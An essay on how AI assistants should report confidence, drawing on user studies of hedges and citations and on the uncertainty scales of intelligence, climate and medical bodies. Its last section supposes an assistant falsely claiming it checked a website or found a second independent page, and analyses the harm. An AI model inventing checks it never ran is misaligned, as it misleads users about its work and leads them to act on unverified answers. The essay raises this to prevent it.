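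*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared users' beliefs with the confidence that the researchers calculated from each model's token probabilities. The models had no search tool, so this was confidence in answers given from memory. People read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The calculated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, but people's estimates had AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.60. The models' usual explanations evidently conveyed little of the information available in their token probabilities.

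The researchers then had the models write explanations with low, medium or high confidence. They selected the cases where the wording matched the model's actual confidence, to simulate an assistant that hedges when it should. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most people lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

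In the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, people could use any resource they liked. The system got four of the eight questions wrong. In the two hedging groups, it hedged half of its answers at random, whether or not they were right.

| What people saw | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly | Confidence in the system's answers (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 |
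| Half with "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 |
| Half with "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 |
| No AI system | | 74.2% | |

Of the two kinds of hedge, only the first-person ones made a significant difference on these measures. They helped even though they carried no information about which answers were wrong, probably because they made people warier of an unreliable system. When the system was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group got 44% of the questions right, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge.

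People would benefit less from being generally wary of a more accurate system, and hedging does harm when the answer is right. On questions the system had answered correctly, participants in the impersonal group were right 95% of the time without a hedge and 83% with one. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. These are good reasons to hedge selectively, which an assistant can do only if its confidence at least partly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

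Displays of uncertainty don't always lower trust. In an exploratory analysis, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that confidence in the AI was lowest in the baseline condition (3.24 out of 5) and highest (3.52) with a display that showed uncertainty at what the study calls the relation level. Explaining why a system is uncertain may have little effect on people's confidence in their decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that this confidence was about the same whether people saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or neither.

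The effects may also be short-lived. Warren and colleagues compared percentages, labels, source information and other indicators in an experiment with 5,151 people. The indicators slightly changed how people saw the chatbot at first, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

### What a citation adds

An assistant that has searched can show its sources as well as its confidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Without explanations, links raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

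Yet links made people more confident in their final answers even when the model was wrong (5.43 on a 7-point scale, against 4.92 with neither links nor an explanation). Some participants wrote that links made an answer more credible just by being there, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the model was wrong, people who opened a link got 37% of questions right, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. People chose whether to click, so opening links may not explain the whole difference.

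The experiment probably makes citations look more useful than they are. The researchers took their links from a real search engine and found that the pages tended to be accurate, even those attached to wrong answers, so a user who opened one could discover the mistake. But when a search agent names last year's chair because it read last year's list, a user who opens the link will only see the same list.

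### Institutions that report two things

Other professions have long had to report both a doubtful claim and how well it is supported. In a review of research on communicating uncertainty, van der Bles and colleagues (2019) distinguish direct uncertainty, which is about a fact, number or hypothesis ("A is probably the chair"), from indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind it ("I have only an undated list to go on").

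Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for analysis by US intelligence agencies. It gives a percentage range for each term of likelihood, and treats an analyst's confidence in a judgement as separate from likelihood. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might mix them up. They must also explain the causes of their uncertainty, such as missing or old information.

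The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also has two scales. Its likelihood terms correspond to probabilities. Its confidence levels depend on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees, and the IPCC tells its authors that these levels are not probabilities. Many medical guideline panels use a system called GRADE. They report the estimated effect of a treatment, rate the certainty of the evidence for that estimate, and separately decide how strongly to recommend the treatment.

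| System | What it reports about the claim | What it reports about the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 203 | Likelihood ("likely" is 55% to 80%) | Confidence, usually low, moderate or high |
| IPCC | Likelihood ("likely" is 66% to 100%) | Confidence, from very low to very high |
| GRADE | Size of the effect, with a range | Certainty, from very low to high |

The need for the right-hand column isn't obvious, because a probability that an analyst has worked out properly is already less extreme when the evidence is weak. In the federation example, a page that is 70% reliable raises the assistant's figure for A from 60% to 78%, while one that is 95% reliable raises it to 97%. Lowering the 78% again because the page was weak would count the same weakness twice.

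The extra report is useful because new evidence can change two equal probabilities by very different amounts. Suppose an assistant is 60% confident from memory that A is the chair, and also that A will win next year's election. A search would change the first figure by about 35 percentage points on average. If the only available news about the election could move the forecast to 65% or 55%, a search would change the second by five points. A search is therefore worth much more for the question about the present chair.

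Even so, when evidence is poor, there is sometimes nothing better to find. The attendance figure for the federation's first meeting may rest on one old member's recollection, with no prospect of a better source. A label such as "low confidence" doesn't distinguish this case from one where more research would help. To help the user decide what to do next, an assistant has to state what its answer rests on and, separately, whether anything could improve it.

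### Whether readers understand such reports

Even the likelihood terms are ambiguous, since "likely" covers 60% under the intelligence directive but not under the IPCC's guidance. Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested the IPCC's terms in 24 countries and found that people read them as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to each term brought people's readings closer to the official meanings.

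Even institutions find it hard to report likelihood and confidence separately. In January 2025 the CIA announced, with low confidence, that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one. The statement gave both the likelihood and the confidence in a single sentence, which the directive seems to forbid. GRADE's recommended wording has a similar weakness. When the certainty of the evidence is moderate, reviewers write that a treatment "probably" reduces strokes, and when the certainty is low, they write that it "may" reduce them. A reader could easily take both words as statements of likelihood.

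Readers respond to the quality of evidence when someone tells them about it. Schneider and colleagues (2021) showed Americans a graphic about eye protection against COVID-19, with or without a note on the quality of the evidence. People who read that the quality was low trusted the information less and thought eye protection less effective. People who got no note responded much like those who read that the quality was high. If users treat chatbots the same way, they will trust an answer that doesn't mention its basis about as much as one they are told rests on good evidence.

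None of these studies shows that readers can keep the two reports separate and use each for its own purpose. The interviews by Warren and colleagues suggest that many chatbot users would struggle to do this, at least if the wording doesn't help them.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its rule of thumb is that a model should mention its doubts if they would, or should, change what the user does. The model should use conversational phrases and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. The document lists several causes of uncertainty, including outdated information and predictions about the future, but doesn't specify whether a model should express doubt about its memory or about its answer.

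Other passages imply answer confidence. OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Apart from "no answer", each outcome depends on whether the answer the user receives is right. The ranking alone doesn't settle when to hedge, though. Suppose a confident right answer is better than a hedged one by g, and a confident wrong answer is worse than a hedged one by l. If p is answer confidence, the model should leave out the hedge when

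p > l / (g + l).

If a confident error does four times as much harm as a needless hedge, the threshold is 80%. If it does nineteen times as much, the threshold is 95%. OpenAI doesn't specify these values but asks for more explicit hedging when the stakes are high.

OpenAI also wants models to search before settling for an uncertain answer, "using reasoning and tools to improve confidence when appropriate". In one example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. Searching the web and giving a dated estimate is acceptable, but presenting the 2022 census figure as current is a violation. In another, the model correctly recalls a string of characters that would normally take a program to compute. Hedging with "If I remember correctly" is a minor fault, but the model may still state the basis of its answer by saying that it recalls the string, after explaining that the string is widespread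 on the web and that a dedicated tool is the best way to compute it.

Under a separate rule on honesty, the assistant should be forthright about its "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions". This rule comes closest to requiring more than one report, since a user can learn what the assistant did as well as how sure it is.

OpenAI has since revised the document. The August 18, 2026 update in its *Model Release Notes* lists a new section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", but gives only the title. Of the three quantities, look-up confidence is closest to a report on capabilities, because it describes what the assistant could find out and not whether a particular claim is true.

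In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and transparent about its own confidence. The natural reading is that this means confidence in the answer it gives, because a model that has read a page but reports only its confidence from memory isn't being open about how confident it is now. Calibration alone doesn't require reporting answer confidence, though, since an assistant that always answers "A, 60%" from memory can be as well calibrated as one that searches.

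Both documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI puts overall compliance with its document at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those rates cover every kind of behaviour, so they don't show how well the models express uncertainty.

### Five policies and three cases

A developer could have an assistant report memory confidence, look-up confidence or answer confidence. It could also report answer confidence together with its basis, or report different quantities at different stages of the work. The table compares these policies in three cases:

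- The assistant remembers A as the chair and hasn't checked. A search would give it an 88% chance of finding the right name.
- The assistant has searched for the chair's name but found only an undated page, 70% reliable, that names A.
- The user wants to know whether A will win next year's election, and the assistant has found the more encouraging of the two possible news reports.

| Policy | Remembered, not checked | One weak page | Forecast |
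| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory confidence | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Look-up confidence, judged before searching | 88% | 88% | 60% |
| Answer confidence | 60% | 78% | 65% |
| Answer confidence with its basis | 60%, from memory, not checked | 78%, from one undated page | 65%, from recent news, and more searching would add little |
| Different figures at different stages | 60% from memory, 88% if it searches | 88% before, then 78% from one undated page | 60% before, then 65% from recent news |

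If the assistant reports its confidence from memory, planted pages can't influence the figure. This also suits a user who wants to know how far to trust the model offline. But the figure stays at 60% whatever the assistant reads, even the federation's own announcement. A user who asked for a search would be right to feel misled.

Look-up confidence is all someone needs to decide whether to hand over a question if they will accept whatever answer comes back. For the forecast, it equals memory confidence, because A would be the best answer after either news report, so a search can't improve the assistant's pick. But the 88% isn't confidence in any particular name, and if a reply contains both "A" and "88%", most listeners will think the assistant is 88% confident in A. The figure is also out of date once the assistant has searched and found only a weak page.

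Answer confidence is the best single figure for a user who has to act on the answer. If the chess club needs 95% before it engraves a trophy, 60% and 78% both mean it should wait. But a percentage alone doesn't help the club decide whether to ask for another search, ring the federation or give up.

When searches are quick and free, the assistant should make any worthwhile ones before answering, so that the user only hears a figure that no such search could improve. But the user has to decide whether to use a paid database or make a phone call, and it helps them to know what the figure is based on. It also helps a user who knows something the assistant doesn't. Someone who knows that the federation held an election last month can discount "78%, from one undated page", but won't know how to adjust a bare 78%, which may already take the election into account.

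For long or expensive tasks, it makes sense to report different figures at different stages. Before a search that costs $20, the user needs memory confidence and look-up confidence to decide whether to pay. Afterwards, answer confidence and its basis are enough. But the user then hears several percentages about what sounds like one question, and the people Warren interviewed had trouble with even one. "I'm 88% confident" followed by "I'm 78% confident" sounds like a change of mind, so it should help to name the event each time, as in "There's an 88% chance that I can find out who the chair is" and "There's a 78% chance that A is the chair".

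In these cases, the most useful reply once the work is done states how confident the AI is in its answer and why. The earlier figures are worth adding only if the user has a decision to make before the search. No published experiment seems to have compared these policies on real users. An experiment could show people the same answers worded in each way and let them choose between acting, paying for another search and doing nothing. The results would show which wording led to the best decisions, which matters more than which one people trusted.

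### The cost of saying more

Stating the basis makes a reply longer, and longer replies can mislead. Steyvers and colleagues found that long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, made people more confident in an answer than short ones of 24 to 34 words. Short explanations made them more confident than a bare sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare sentence.

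Those explanations mostly argued for the answer, whereas a statement of basis can point out a weakness. Readers can notice weaknesses, at least sometimes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that people agreed with 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 70% when it contradicted itself. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, so the difference may partly reflect those particular questions.

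Length matters most in research reports. If a report makes 40 claims and uses 15 words to explain the basis of each, it gains 600 words that few people will read. Under OpenAI's rule of thumb, it would explain the basis only of claims where doubt would change what the reader does. If there are five of those, it gains 75 words. The assistant then has to be sure that the other 35 are well enough supported to go without comment, since readers seem to assume that evidence is good unless told otherwise. A single sentence could cover them, such as "Everything else comes from the federation's own site."

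### Checks that never happened

An assistant can misstate the basis for its answer even when its percentage is right. Suppose the assistant recalls A with 60% confidence, runs no search, and writes, "I checked the federation's site: A, 97%," and the club engraves A on the trophy. If a right name is worth 1 and a wrong one −19, engraving A has an expected value of 0.60 − 0.40 × 19 = −7, compared with zero for leaving the trophy blank.

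In that example the percentage is also wrong, so a calibration test would eventually catch it. But suppose the assistant writes, "I checked two sites and they disagree: A, 60%," and the 60% is perfectly calibrated. The user will still conclude that searching has already failed and won't ask for the search that would probably have settled the question. None of the scores described so far would detect this fault, because they all compare confidence with whether the answer was right.

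False confirmation also does harm when the user already has evidence. If the club secretary has read a page naming A, the chance that A is wrong is about 1 in 30. If the assistant then falsely claims to have found a second, independent page, the secretary should put that chance at about 1 in 540, so the invented check makes the error look 18 times less likely. Most users wouldn't discover the invention, judging by the 189 people who never opened a link.

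Developers can prevent much of this by taking the basis from the program's record of searches instead of the model's account of them. One mock-up that Warren and colleagues showed users had a button marked "Researched", which opened to show how many sources the chatbot had consulted. A record like this can prove that the assistant opened a page, but not that the page answered the question or that the assistant read it correctly. The interviewee who took high confidence to mean "already verified" might well read "Researched" the same way, but "Opened two pages, neither from the federation" would be harder to misread.
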